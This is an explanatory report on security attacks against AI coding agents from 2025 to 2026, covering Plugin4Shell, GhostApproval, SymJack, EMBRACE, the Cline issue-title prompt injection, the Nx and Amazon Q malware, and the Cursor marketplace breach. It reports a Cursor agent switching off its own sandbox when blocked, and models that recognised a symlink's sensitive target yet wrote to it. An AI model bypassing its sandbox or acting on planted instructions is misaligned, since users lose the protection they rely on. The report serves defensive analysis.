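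Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version of a plugin, the attacker's code could reach people who had installed a harmless version months before. AIR calls this zero-click. The term fits this attack better than most attacks on coding tools, because the victim doesn't have to type a request about the hostile content.

The attacker must control a plugin's repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and changing it later or by taking over someone else's. AIR had tried the first approach in earlier research, with a plugin that reached more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. That experiment did not use Plugin4Shell.

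AIR also describes Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. That claim is doubtful because Donenfeld and Vanunu had described their Claude Code attacks as supply-chain attacks seven months earlier, noting that the hostile settings could spread through shared projects. Plugin4Shell added a way around the precaution that careful users and marketplaces were already taking.

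| Company | Product | Position on Plugin4Shell by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179 |
| OpenAI | Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 |
| GitHub (Microsoft) | Copilot | No fixed version publicly reported |
| Google | Gemini CLI | No fix planned, users told to move to Antigravity |

The Copilot entry is based on reports from September and October. Trent (2026) wrote in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* on 26 October that Microsoft had no fix when AIR published, but did not mention any later change. Microsoft may have changed Copilot without announcing it, as Cursor seems to have done with the git.exe flaw.

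GitHub disputes how much a fix would help. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform doesn't allow branch names that imitate a hash. AIR confirms this but points out that Copilot can also install plugins from other sites. Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow such branch names.

GitHub's rule protects users of any coding agent from the branch-name attack, as long as the plugin is hosted on GitHub. It does not protect Copilot users whose plugins are hosted elsewhere. If Copilot itself checked the delivered version of each plugin, its users would be protected wherever the plugin was hosted. Until then, companies can limit Copilot users to plugins hosted on GitHub.

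Google's answer means existing Gemini CLI users can either keep using an exposed tool or switch to a different product. Antigravity has also had security problems, including the two sandbox escapes that Pillar reported.

### Which repairs work

The simplest fix is for the tool to start no programs until the developer agrees. This stopped Check Point's attack through MCP servers and delays startup only slightly. But the fix has to cover every program the tool runs for its own purposes, including Git, as the Copilot CLI flaw showed. It also doesn't protect developers who agree without understanding what they are being asked.

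That "yes" means more when the prompt names what will run. Gemini CLI lists the project's MCP servers, but the attacker chooses the names, and a server called "linter" (a common type of code checker) would look normal, so the prompt has to show the full command too. Adversa AI also found that a long command could scroll out of view in Cursor's dialog for installing MCP servers before the developer approved it. Adversa AI recommends a separate question for each new server, with "no" preselected. That would help most in projects with one or two servers, because people facing ten questions would probably start clicking through them without reading.

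Automated verification doesn't depend on the developer's attention. Fixing Plugin4Shell required only comparing the requested hash with the delivered one, and Cursor's fix for git.exe checks where the program came from. However, a correct hash proves only that the plugin's files are the ones somebody reviewed. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin can pin the address of an MCP server, but whoever runs that server can change what it returns at any time, without a new commit or a review. A reviewer can also miss a malicious instruction in a skill, and the plugin will still pass the hash check.

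Managed settings can protect people who never read the prompts. Claude Code has a managed settings file that overrides all settings in a project. A company can use it to stop projects from approving their own MCP servers or to allow only servers on the company's list, and individual developers can create one too. Adversa AI recommends this as the strongest protection available without a change by Anthropic. It would prefer that Claude Code ignore such approvals in every file inside the project. Adversa AI argues that nobody has a good reason to put them there, but Donenfeld and Vanunu describe a legitimate use, giving a team the same tools without manual setup. Developers could still get that convenience by approving the servers once in their personal settings.

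The managed file also needs protection. Cymulate found that on Windows, in Claude Code version 2.0.76, any user of a shared computer could write to the file and add a hook that would run whenever another user started Claude Code. Anthropic has fixed this flaw, which is tracked as CVE-2026-35603. A lock in Claude Code applies only to that tool, so companies that use several coding tools have to check which project files each one reads. Cursor, for example, ran Claude Code's hooks until version 3.0.0.

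## July to November 2026: approval prompts, and who answers for a trusted folder

Once a developer has trusted a project, approval prompts are often their last chance to stop the agent. Developers who see too many prompts stop reading them closely, and an incorrect prompt can mislead even someone who reads every word. On 8 July 2026, Wiz published research on six coding assistants whose prompts were misleading, late or missing, and named the pattern GhostApproval.

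### An edit that lands somewhere else

Wiz built a project containing a symbolic link to a sensitive file outside the workspace, disguised as an ordinary settings file. The project's README contained an instruction to add a line to the settings file. When a developer asked the agent to set up the project, the agent followed the README and added the line to the sensitive file.

In the main example, the link pointed to the file that controls who can log in to the machine remotely. The Hacker News notes that this helps an attacker only if they can reach a remote-login service on the machine. Another version, which changed the terminal's startup file, requires no such service. There was no sign in July that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

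In Cursor, this was the same bug as DuneSlide's link flaw, CVE-2026-50549, and Cursor's advisory credits both research teams. Cato's version needed no approval, but in Wiz's version the developer approved an edit, which raised the question of who was responsible for the result.

### Wrong name, late prompt, no prompt

Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity showed an approval prompt before writing to a file, but the prompt named the link instead of the file it pointed to. A developer who clicked "Accept" on what looked like a change to a project setting changed the linked file instead. To fix this, the editor has to follow the link before it displays the prompt.

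Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote the file before asking for approval. Amazon Q then offered an "Undo" button and Windsurf offered "Accept" and "Reject", so rejecting the edit only reversed a change that had already taken effect. This order is defensible for source code, because the developer can try a change before deciding, but it is much riskier for a file that another program may act on immediately. Showing the correct file name would not have fixed this, because the developer would have seen it only after the file had changed.

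Augment showed no approval prompt for writing or reading. When the researchers asked it about cloud keys in the project, it followed a link to a file of fake keys outside the workspace and displayed them in the chat. This was not yet a leak, because the developer is allowed to see those keys. But the keys were then in the agent's context, and an attacker could try to use planted text to make the agent send them elsewhere.

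### What the models had noticed

Some models write out their reasoning before they request a tool call. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the reasoning identified the file as a link to Claude's own settings, but the prompt only asked whether to edit the harmless-looking file. Amazon Q and Augment also identified the true target in their reasoning and then wrote to it. (Wiz attributes one identical sentence to both Claude Code and Augment, which may be a copying mistake, but it quotes a different sentence for Claude Code as well.)

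Wiz sums this up as "The agent knew. The user didn't." The approval prompt is written by ordinary program code, which can look up the link's destination and show it without consulting the model. Including the model's reasoning in the prompt would be a poor safeguard, because the model may not notice a link, and planted text may influence how it describes one. The reasoning is more useful as evidence that a model can recognise an unusual target and carry on regardless, perhaps because the user had told it to follow the README.

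### Six vendors, three kinds of response

| Product | Finding | Vendor's response | Fix | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote first, then offered "Undo" | Accepted, CVE-2026-12958 | Language server 1.69.0 | 27 May 2026 |
| Antigravity | Prompt named the link | Accepted, CVE number pending in July | Fixed | 22 May 2026 |
| Cursor | Prompt named the link | Accepted, CVE-2026-50549 | Version 3.0 | 2 April 2026 |
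| Claude Code | Prompt named the link | Declined as outside its threat model | Now warns about links | Disputed |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged on 24 February | None announced | As of 8 July 2026 |
| Windsurf | Wrote first, then offered "Reject" | Acknowledged on 23 June | None announced | As of 8 July 2026 |

The language server is a background component of Amazon Q that normally updates automatically. Amazon and Google each took about 12 weeks to release a fix.

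The entries for Augment and Windsurf date from publication, and either company may have released a fix since. There is little evidence that they were working on fixes, although Wiz's table lists both as "in progress" and The Hacker News writes that they are. Augment had promised an update and not sent one, and Windsurf's owner, Cognition, took 16 weeks to confirm that it had received the report. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes both companies as having gone quiet, which fits Wiz's timeline better.

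Windsurf had been hard to reach before. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* (2025) says that in mid-2025 the company acknowledged a report of data leaks within days but answered none of the questions that followed, and Rehberger published after three months. Until the release notes of Windsurf or Augment mention a fix for links, it is safest to follow The Hacker News' advice and keep both tools away from untrusted projects.

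### SymJack: approving the copy of a video

Adversa AI published a similar attack on command-line agents six weeks before GhostApproval. *SymJack* (Utevsky, 2026) describes a project whose instruction file tells the agent to copy a video into the documentation folder. The video is really a settings file, and its destination is a link to the agent's own configuration. After the copy, the configuration lists the attacker's MCP server, which starts the next time the developer launches the agent.

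The attack worked in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and its successor Antigravity CLI, Cursor's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Grok Build, a coding agent from xAI. These agents' own editing tools check for sensitive file names, but the instructions told the agent to write the file with a terminal command, which avoids those checks. The approval prompt then showed the command exactly as the model had written it, with two harmless file names.

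Utevsky counts this as one click, although his detailed account of the Claude Code test includes two approved copies, a trust prompt and a restart. On a build server that trusts its projects and approves commands automatically, the attack needs no click. Windows users have some protection because Windows normally requires special rights to create symbolic links.

In most of Utevsky's SymJack tests, the link pointed to a configuration file inside the workspace, so the warning Wiz recommends for writes outside the workspace would not have appeared. Copilot CLI, for example, warned about links that left the project but not about those that stayed in it. An editor has to find the link's true destination and then check whether the file there is sensitive, wherever it is.

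The vendors were less receptive than they were to Wiz:

- Anthropic rejected the report as out of scope.
- Google called the attack a user attacking themselves and regarded the approval as intended behaviour.
- OpenAI called it theoretical, since the user approves the copy.
- Cursor closed it as a duplicate of an earlier report about links.
- xAI and GitHub had not replied when Utevsky last updated his account on 27 May.

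Google had released its fix for Antigravity's misleading prompt only days earlier. The products differ, and SymJack uses a terminal command instead of an edit, but in both cases the developer sees the same kind of false information. Cursor's answer is more consistent. But Utevsky tested a version of its command-line agent from 20 May, seven weeks after version 3.0 of the editor, so the editor's fix evidently did not cover that agent.

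SecurityWeek's *‘SymJack’ Attack Turns AI Coding Agents Into Supply Chain Attack Delivery Systems* argues that SymJack is not a bug in the agents, because they simply follow instructions and the user could refuse the copy. That is true of the language model but not of the program around it, which wrote the approval prompt and could have checked the copy's actual destination.

### Anthropic's case: the user said yes twice

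Anthropic closed Wiz's report the day after receiving it. It replied that users must confirm they trust a directory before a session starts, and that in this case the user had then approved a permission prompt. Anthropic therefore said that a malicious link in a trusted directory "falls outside of the Claude Code threat model".

There is a good argument for this position. A project that the user has trusted can already start MCP servers and run hooks with the user's rights, so an attacker who controls its contents can run a program directly, without tricking anyone into editing a startup file. A vendor's responsibility also needs a limit. Promising to protect users from everything in a project they had chosen to trust would make the vendor responsible for every build script and test in it, which developers expect to run without interference.

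But this argument holds only if the more direct routes are open. A company can use managed settings to block a project's hooks and MCP servers, but its developers would still have been exposed to a misleading edit prompt. A developer who inspects a project before trusting it could spot a hostile MCP entry, but in SymJack the configuration files are empty until the developer approves the copy.

Anthropic's reliance on the second "yes" is also awkward, because Claude Code would not need to ask about individual edits if trusting the folder were enough. Anthropic could answer that those prompts are meant to catch the model's mistakes, not to stop attackers. Even then, the prompt has to name the right file, because legitimate projects contain links too, and a developer can't catch an accidental change to a personal file if the prompt shows a different name.

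### Wiz's case: consent needs accurate information

Wiz argues that approving an edit to one file is not consenting to an edit to another. The argument is convincing for symbolic links, because the editor can find a link's destination almost instantly, whereas the developer would have to examine every file in the project before each approval.

The principle that consent requires complete information is harder to apply as a general rule, because no prompt can list everything a command will do. The setup command in 0DIN's demonstration fetched its real instructions from a server only when it ran, so nobody could validly approve a command of that kind under such a rule. A narrower rule would make the vendor responsible for reporting what its program can establish before asking, such as where a file will be written, and the developer responsible for deciding whether to allow the write.

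Wiz does not claim to have the definitive answer, but it notes that "the majority of vendors" treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it. Its own table lists only three of the six vendors as having done so. Google responded differently to SymJack, which suggests that a vendor's decision about one report does not always reflect a settled view on responsibility.

Amazon and Anthropic differ on whether an attack that requires a trusted workspace counts as a vulnerability. According to The Hacker News, the bulletin that covers GhostApproval also covers CVE-2026-12957, which let a malicious project load a configuration file and steal the developer's Amazon cloud keys. Amazon gave the flaw a CVE number even though the attack worked only after the developer had trusted the workspace.

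OpenAI's position resembles Anthropic's, but its prompt is weaker. PromptArmor's *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files* explains that Codex shows a prompt when someone first runs it in a folder. The prompt warns about prompt injection, but answering "yes" also loads the project's configuration, which can run code immediately. OpenAI replied that the user had already accepted the risk, although the prompt described a different one.

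### When Claude Code began to warn

On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that Claude Code 2.1.32 had shipped with a warning about links on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Anthropic attributed the change to its own internal review. An earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

If that is right, Anthropic did not reject the report and then quietly copy the fix. However, Wiz's table lists version 2.1.42 for Claude Code, which is later than 2.1.32 and should have included the warning. The warning may have covered only some links, or the table may not give the exact version Wiz tested. Wiz confirms only that versions from 2.1.173 onward follow links and warn before writing to sensitive files.

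Utevsky saw no warning in version 2.1.128 and several new ones in 2.1.129. This is consistent with Anthropic's account, because the February warning applied to Claude Code's editing tools, while SymJack used a terminal command. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* dates the warning to around the time Wiz revealed its findings, which fits neither account.

The change in 2.1.129 was also less complete than Utevsky suggests when he writes that Claude Code now shows the real destination. In his comparison of the two versions, the newer one clearly named the user's global configuration file. For a project's MCP file, it warned that the file was sensitive but still gave the name of the link. For a private login key, the only hint was in another option, which offered to always allow access to the key's folder, and someone who pressed the default "Yes" could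 easily miss it.

Under Anthropic's threat model, the user was responsible for a deceptive link, but the company still changed its product to give users better information about links. Improving a product beyond what its threat model requires is not dishonest. However, because Anthropic did not class the problem as a vulnerability, there was no advisory to tell people on older versions why they should update.

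### EMBRACE: browsers inside the editor

Another dispute over the trust prompt arose in October. Many coding tools now have a built-in browser where the agent can preview a web application or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, the company Forever Security published flaws in five of these browsers under the name EMBRACE.

An ordinary browser treats every page as potentially hostile. A page can't run commands on the computer, a local file opened in the browser can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar displays. According to Help Net Security, the vendors had relaxed these protections in their browsers so that the agent could preview local projects and read open pages. In each of the five products, one of the three protections failed.

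| Product | What failed | Vendor's response to Forever Security | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A page could make the agent request a command | None | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could display a false address | Fixed before Forever filed a report | Fixed in 1.1.29 on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | A local page could read files anywhere on the disk | Declined | Apparently fixed |
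| VS Code | A local page could read files anywhere on the disk | Declined | Open |
| Codex | A local page could read files anywhere on the disk | None since the report of 27 July | Open |

The entry for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, is an inference. Help Net Security describes only the holes in Codex and VS Code as still open, but it gives no date or version for a fix by Anthropic.

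The Cursor attack depended on the model and did not work every time. The developer saw a harmless button on the page, while the agent read a hidden command behind it and asked to run it. One keypress approved the command. When the sandbox blocked it, the agent switched the sandbox off. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) describes malicious pages that persuade agents to disable their own safeguards, but by Help Net Security's account, the page did not ask for this and the agent did it to complete the task. That is more worrying, because a filter for suspicious instructions would have found no instruction to disable the sandbox.

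The file-reading attacks began with a project disguised as a financial report. The developer asked the agent to set it up, the agent displayed a link to a page in the project, and the developer clicked it. The page collected private keys and passwords from across the disk and sent them out. Codex did not restrict such a page to its project folder. VS Code and Claude Desktop did, but the restriction did not cover background scripts that the page started.

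### The trust prompt as an answer to EMBRACE

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports, citing the trust prompt. Microsoft does at least warn users, in Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* documentation, that any file an agent reads could contain a prompt injection. It recommends opening a project in Restricted Mode until they have reviewed it for malicious content.

As in Cursor, Restricted Mode disables the agents. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Help Net Security that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" because of this, and that the prompt provides no protection. He gives no figures, and the prompt does protect people who only want to read the code. His criticism is reasonable for people who want to use the agent, because they have to trust the folder first.

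The folder limit is the better argument against the vendors. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted what a local page could read even in a trusted project. The vendors would have had no reason to build that limit if trusting a project meant letting it read the whole disk. The limit failed to do what it was evidently meant to do, which is normally enough to call it a flaw, even if a trusted project could have caused the same harm in another way.

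Anthropic's decisions were also inconsistent. It declined Forever's report of 23 July but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day. The reports may have differed in ways that mattered, but the outcome may also have depended on who reviewed them, as it did at Cursor, whose security team overturned the company's first rejection of DuneSlide within days.

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is also advertising. He still considers the technical details well documented, and the fixes in Cursor and Copilot support at least the findings about those two tools.

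For Codex and VS Code, Weizman recommends listing the projects that each machine trusts and searching those projects' web pages for the pattern described in the research. The search finds only pages that resemble the published attack. It is simpler to open pages from an unfamiliar project in an ordinary browser, which does not let a local file read the rest of the disk.

### A repair without an announcement

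In September 2026, the developers of the open-source coding agent OpenCode fixed a flaw in how it handled sign-ins to MCP servers, but they published no security advisory to inform users.

Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* had already described this kind of flaw in other programs that connect to MCP servers. These programs open a browser at an address the server supplies so that the user can sign in. If a program passes that address to the operating system unchecked, a malicious server can supply text that the system runs as a command, without involving the model.

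An earlier OpenCode flaw did receive a CVE number, in January. A background service let any program on the machine, and in some cases any website the user visited, run commands. OSV's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 and lists version 1.0.216 as the fix. A company that compared its installed version with the public record would have found that flaw but not the one fixed in September.

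The usual reason for keeping quiet about a fixed flaw, to give users time to update, is weak for an open-source project. Anyone can compare the code before and after the fix, so an attacker who looks for such fixes can find the flaw before users know they need to update.

### What a yearly count of CVE numbers measures

As of 29 September 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database listed 15 entries for Claude Code and 10 for Cursor for the year. Mittelstandcafe published these figures in a press release from Provimedia, a German company that sells a checking package for coding agents. Provimedia searched the database by product name and counted every entry that described the tool itself as affected. It then compared the result with the CVE programme's list and found the same entries.

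The totals depend on which products are counted as part of each tool. Provimedia included Cursor's cloud agent but left out Claude Desktop and the component that runs Claude Code in GitHub's automated jobs, so a count by company instead of by tool could give a different result. Provimedia gave no comparable figures for Copilot, Codex or Gemini CLI because their makers do not keep all their advisories in the tool's own repository, which ruled out a second, independent count.

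Claude Code's five additional entries don't show that it is less safe than Cursor, because an entry can describe a critical flaw or a minor one. Cursor's total includes the DuneSlide working-directory flaw, which the database's analysts scored 9.8. Claude Code's includes CVE-2026-46406, in which a command for copying the agent's answers saved them to a file that other users of the same computer could read. The analysts scored that flaw 6.1, and GitHub scored it 4.4 under the newer version of the scoring system.

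Wiz found related GhostApproval flaws in six products, but when it published, only Amazon Q and Cursor had CVE numbers for them, so the count left out the other four. Cursor's number also covered Cato's discovery. Augment and Windsurf had announced no fix and had no CVE number, so they would have looked better in a yearly total than the two companies that had fixed their products and said so. Utevsky lists no CVE number for SymJack in any of the six tools.

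A high count can also mean that many researchers are examining a product, or that its maker readily publishes advisories. The counts would be a better measure of safety if every vendor defined vulnerabilities the same way, but Amazon and Anthropic disagree about flaws that appear only after a user has trusted a folder. Provimedia itself warns that the number of entries reveals little about a tool's security while vendors report flaws differently. It recommends that teams check their installed versions against the vendors' advisories, which works for any fix a vendor has announced.

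## July 2025 to November 2026: attacks on real developers

By mid-2025, researchers had shown many times that planted text could take over a coding agent. The criminals who attacked developers over the next year and a half mostly used older methods. They published fake extensions, altered genuine ones and stole keys. Few of their attacks relied on prompt injection, though it played a part in at least one, against users of a coding agent called Cline. In two other attacks, the attackers' own code used an agent already on the victim's machine.

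### Cline: from an issue title to a stolen publishing key

Cline is open source, and its developers used Claude to sort new issues on GitHub. An automated job put each issue's title into Claude's prompt. Any GitHub user could write these titles, and Claude could run commands on the build server.

The sorting job had no key for publishing Cline. But a project's jobs on GitHub can share a cache of downloaded files, and Cline's nightly release job, which had publishing keys, used that cache. An attacker who controlled the sorting agent could plant files there for the release job to load. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February, after getting no answer. Cline then removed the sorting job and began replacing its keys, but missed one that still worked.

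On 17 February, someone used that key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, without users' permission. Version 2.3.0 stayed up for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. Cline withdrew it, released version 2.4.0 and switched to temporary credentials for publishing.

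According to Khan, someone had found the test he ran on a copy of the project and used the same method on Cline itself. If so, the theft was zero-click even in the strict sense, because it relied on prompt injection in a job that started whenever an issue arrived, without a click from anyone at Cline. Users did have to install or update Cline to receive OpenClaw. The harm to them was limited because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the same key would have let the attacker publish something much worse.

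### Malicious code that asks an agent to do the work

In July 2025, an outsider used a GitHub token with too many permissions to add code to the public source of Amazon Q's extension for VS Code. AWS unknowingly shipped it in version 1.84. The code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with a prompt to wipe the user's machine and delete their cloud resources. AWS said a syntax error stopped the code from working, and that no changes were made to customers' systems. The company replaced the token and released version 1.85 without the code.

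The attacker's code passed the text directly to the agent, in the place where the user's request normally goes, so this was not indirect prompt injection, in which an agent comes across the text while doing another task. Training a model to distrust web pages and files does little against an instruction that arrives as the user's request.

The attack on Nx, a tool for managing large JavaScript projects, used the same idea in August 2025, and this time the code worked. The attackers stole a publishing token through a flaw in one of Nx's automated GitHub jobs, which ran part of a pull request's title as a command. This step did not involve a language model. They then published altered versions of Nx on npm, containing a script that ran during installation on macOS and Linux.

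The script looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts turned off and asked it to list files that might hold cryptocurrency wallets or keys. The script also collected GitHub and npm tokens and uploaded everything to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Wiz found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens in the leaked data. The altered versions were available for a few hours before npm removed them.

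The attackers used the agents for convenience and could have written the file search themselves. Describing the search in plain English saves them from listing every place where a wallet might be, and security software may overlook a search run by a program the developer installed. Most victims had installed or updated Nx. Some had only opened their editor, because Nx's VS Code extension downloaded the latest release of Nx to check its version number.

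### Fake extensions

The largest loss by a single developer in these cases came from a fake extension and did not involve an agent. In July 2025, SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reported an investigation by the security company Kaspersky. A developer who used Cursor had searched for an extension for Solidity, a language for programs that run on a blockchain, and installed a fake with the same logo and description as the real one. The fake did nothing useful, but it downloaded software that collects passwords and wallet data, which probably led to the theft of $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

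The copy came from Open VSX, a public marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. Editors built on VS Code's source, such as Cursor, depend on it because Microsoft reserves its marketplace for its own products. In a search for "solidity", the fake ranked fourth and the real extension eighth, although the real one had more downloads. Kaspersky thinks the fake ranked higher partly because it had been updated more recently. After Open VSX removed the fake, another appeared under a name that differed from the real developer's only by a capital "I" in place of a lowercase "l", two letters that look identical in Cursor.

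SC Media's *Illicit extensions target VSCode, Cursor, Windsurf* describes a group called WhiteCobra that uploaded two dozen malicious extensions to Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX. The group could prepare a new campaign in under three hours.

After another incident that year, the Eclipse Foundation announced in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that Open VSX would automatically scan extensions at publication. Such scans can catch a fake like the Solidity extension, but they could not have caught the attack on Cursor's marketplace a year later, because that attacker never published anything on Open VSX.

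### October 2026: how a key given to Fireworks led into Cursor

Fireworks AI runs and trains models for other companies, and Cursor was a customer. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports two break-ins. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and attributes it to a well-known criminal group that attacks for money. The second began on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the intruders reached those machines the next day.

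Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a storage area where the two companies shared data. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces what happened after Fireworks exposed that key, though it is unclear which of the two break-ins was responsible:

1. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to use them for training.
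2. A few of the records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. With these, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor's staff used.
3. Those services held archived source code, customer support emails, summaries of some agent conversations and credentials that customers had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace.

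The coding agents mattered in this account because their session records contained secrets that the agents had read or been given. Prompt injection does not appear in the account.

Cursor says that the records exposed fewer than 0.05% of users and contained keys for fewer than 0.01% of customers, but a handful of working keys was enough for the attacker. Cursor does not give the totals behind those percentages. For every million users, 0.05% would be 500 people.

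The company also says the attacker did not reach customers' code repositories, the systems that run Cursor or the keys that sign its updates. The last activity it saw was on 1 November, and it blocked that attempt.

### Eleven hours in the marketplace

The altered extension was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October. It carried Anthropic's name and the extension's real identifier because the attacker had replaced files behind a genuine listing. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security pointed out in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) that checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real.

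The security company Phorion found that the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. The developer did not have to open Claude Code or type anything. The code then tried to set up lasting access through SSH, a standard way of logging in to a machine remotely:

- It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the user's account.
- It opened a connection to the attacker's server that someone there could use to reach the machine, and retried about every 60 seconds if the connection dropped.
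- It arranged to start again after a reboot.
- It sent the attacker the machine's name, the user's Git email address and similar details, along with the names of up to 40 settings that looked like keys or passwords. It did not send their values.

Logging in also required the machine's own SSH service to be running. The code tried to turn the service on, but this needs administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked. On macOS, a mistake in the code also often made it skip this step. Cursor concludes that the attacker could not have logged in to most machines. Phorion is more cautious, because a Mac was open to the attacker if its owner had already enabled remote login, and would have become so if its owner enabled it later. The danger from the connection itself ended when the hosting company took the attacker's server offline at Cursor's request.

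Phorion first reported finding the malicious version on Open VSX. Sharma disputed this the next day, and Cursor said in its November statement that Open VSX never had it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that Microsoft confirmed its own marketplace and the npm version of Claude Code were unaffected, and that Anthropic told Microsoft nobody had broken into its systems.

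### Recipients and victims

Cursor's first notice said that at most 5,000 users "were affected", and CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* repeated this. The November statement says more carefully that at most 5,000 users who requested certain versions that day "potentially received" the malicious build. That figure is an upper limit on downloads, and Cursor gives no number for machines where the code ran or where the attacker logged in.

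The attacker's key had a recognisable label, so finding it on a machine shows that the code ran there, but not that anyone logged in. Cursor's published check reports a machine without the key as "not impacted", which is slightly too strong, because an attacker who had got in could have deleted the key afterwards. Phorion recommends searching the machine's records for SSH logins with that key to find out whether anyone logged in. These logins would appear to come from the machine itself, because the attacker's connection ran through a program already on it, so a company that only looked for logins from unfamiliar addresses would miss them.

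Uninstalling the extension did not remove the other files it had installed. Cursor published clean-up scripts for macOS and Windows, and told users to isolate affected machines, consider rebuilding them, and replace every credential accessible from them.

### Stolen keys beyond Cursor

Fireworks was one of many affected platforms. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that, according to Wiz, at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications disclosed security incidents between October and early November. Wiz found no flaw common to the incidents and too little evidence to attribute them to a single group. In several cases, the intruders wanted keys to AI models, which they can resell or use at the owner's expense.

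Coding agents were a target for the same reason. On 16 October, attackers broke into OpenCode Console, which stores users' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other services. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) says users reported charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. OpenCode warned users on 17 October. By 20 October it had not disclosed how the attackers got in, so it was not publicly known whether an agent was involved.

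### Searches for planted text

Researchers can also estimate the threat by looking for injections. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* collected 43 from GitHub. These show that people do put instructions for agents in public projects, but not that anyone lost anything as a result.

A search of public projects also misses text planted in a company's chat channels, private issue trackers or email, including the routes that CurXecute and EchoLeak used. An attacker can also delete an issue after the agent has read it, or run a website that shows the planted text only to visitors that look like agents. The people who get caught are likely to be careless attackers, pranksters and researchers, so the 43 texts may be weaker than what a serious attacker would write.

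### Why an injection leaves few traces

A tampered extension is fairly easy to investigate afterwards because thousands of people receive the same file, and any of them can compare it with the original. Phorion, for example, could analyze the Claude Code extension and publish what the extension did. A successful injection can be harder to investigate because it may leave only a sentence in an issue and a command on one developer's machine.

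The command looks ordinary because the agent runs under the developer's account and does the things developers do, such as reading settings, installing libraries and contacting GitHub. An operating system's log may show that the editor started a command, but not which sentence led the model to issue it. To find the cause, an investigator needs the full conversation, including every file and web page the agent read, which many developers and companies won't have kept. The victim may conclude that the agent made a mistake, or never notice that a key was stolen.

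Keeping more records would help companies investigate injections, but it also creates a security risk. In the Cursor incident, the attacker got into the company's services because someone had kept records of agent sessions that contained live credentials. A company that keeps session records therefore has to remove secrets from them before storing them, which is difficult to do completely, and delete records it no longer needs.

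For these reasons, an official entry such as CISA's "no known exploitation" for DuneSlide mainly means that nobody had reported an attack. But people notice empty wallets and huge bills whatever caused them, and if injection were already a common way of stealing from developers, more investigations of such losses would probably have traced them to it. Criminals also have little reason to rely on an unreliable model while fake extensions still work. The record is consistent with prompt injection being a real but rarely used method of attack. It is much weaker evidence about quiet, targeted attacks, in which the thief wants a company's source code and has no reason to run up a bill.

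### What would have limited each attack

| Attack | Did it need prompt injection? | What the victim did | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | No, code passed the prompt to the agent | Installed or updated the extension | A GitHub token with fewer rights |
| Fake Solidity extension, July 2025 | No | Chose and installed it | A wallet on a separate machine |
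| Nx, August 2025 | No, code passed the prompt to the agent | Installed Nx, or only opened an editor | A delay before installing new versions |
| Cline, February 2026 | Yes, to steal the key, by Khan's account | Installed or updated Cline | Separate caches and temporary publishing credentials |
| OpenCode Console, October 2026 | Unknown | Stored keys with the service | Spending limits on each key |
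| Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | No | Installed or updated the extension | Credentials that expire |

Expiring credentials would have interrupted the Cursor attack early. The session records were mostly from 2025, but some of the keys in them still worked in autumn 2026. If Cursor's services had required new credentials every month, most of what the attacker found would have been useless.

Wiz investigated two stolen AI keys and found that someone had tested each with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. Heavy use began on the fourth day for one key, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and on the seventh day for the other, with about 1.7 million in 13 hours. The two keys' combined usage came to more than $100,000 at list prices. Keys that lasted only a day would have expired before the heavy use began. Thieves would presumably move faster if such keys became normal,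 so capping spending also makes sense. Seemant Sehgal of the security company BreachLock recommends a separate key for each project, with a cap set at the AI provider, where a thief who controls the coding tool can't change it.

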